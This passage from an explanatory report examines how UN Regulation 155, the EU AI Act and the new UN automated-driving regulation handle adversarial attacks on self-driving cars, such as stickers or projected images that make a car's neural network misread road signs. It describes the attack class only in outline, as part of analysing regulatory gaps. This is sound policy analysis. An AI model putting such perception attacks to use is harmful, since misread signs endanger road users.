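Researchers' demonstrations on production cars show that attacks are possible, but they don't show how often criminals try them. A real attack might be hard to recognise, so a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A sticker on a sign looks like vandalism, a projected sign disappears when the projector is switched off, and a car that misreads an altered sign behaves much like one that misreads an ordinary sign.

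Manufacturers are in the best position to know whether their vehicles are being attacked. Regulation 155 requires them to monitor their vehicles for attacks and keep data that investigators can analyse. They must also report at least once a year to the authority that approves their vehicles, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish these reports.

It is also unclear whether a deceptive poster would count as a cyber-attack, because it involves no tampering with the car's electronics. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal on what manufacturers of automated driving systems should report. The proposal would widen one category from a "compromised" electronic control unit to any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. Even the wider wording does not settle whether the category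 covers a poster that the camera records accurately but the network misreads.

### What the rules require in late 2026

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type, protect against the risks it finds, and test the protection before approval. An annex lists the threats that every assessment must cover. Most concern servers, wireless connections, software updates and access to the car's data, and the regulation does not name adversarial examples.

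Two entries come close to covering altered signs. One is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". The other is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor. The countermeasure listed for it is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not help against a sticker, because someone can put a sticker on a sign without access to the car. However, manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and must find another countermeasure if the listed one is insufficient. An approval authority could use these clauses to ask about altered signs, but it doesn't have to.

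Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "adversarial examples" and poisoned training data.

But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. An EU authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to the laws governing that approval. In the version in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a short list of articles covers high-risk AI in vehicles, and Article 15 is not on it. This will not change on 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for AI in other regulated products.

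The link to vehicles is indirect. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain detailed vehicle safety rules on AI components. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* has the same wording for the main law on vehicle approval. Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than adopting it, so resistance to adversarial examples could become binding for cars only if the Commission writes it into those rules. The July amendments also let member states permit road tests that check whether a vehicle's AI meets the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 15.

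The UN's vehicle forum adopted a new regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

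The draft rules will require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists some of the requirements for the system, such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law and including cybersecurity measures. The rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Whether anyone drives a car past an altered sign before approval may therefore depend on whether the manufacturer chooses to include such a test or the reviewer asks for one.

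Reviewers may not be well prepared to ask about such weaknesses. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* summarises a proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles. One reason the proposal gives is that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers use machine learning to develop safety functions. Regulation 155 requires authorities to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It gives three technical standards as examples of that knowledge, but does not include ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.
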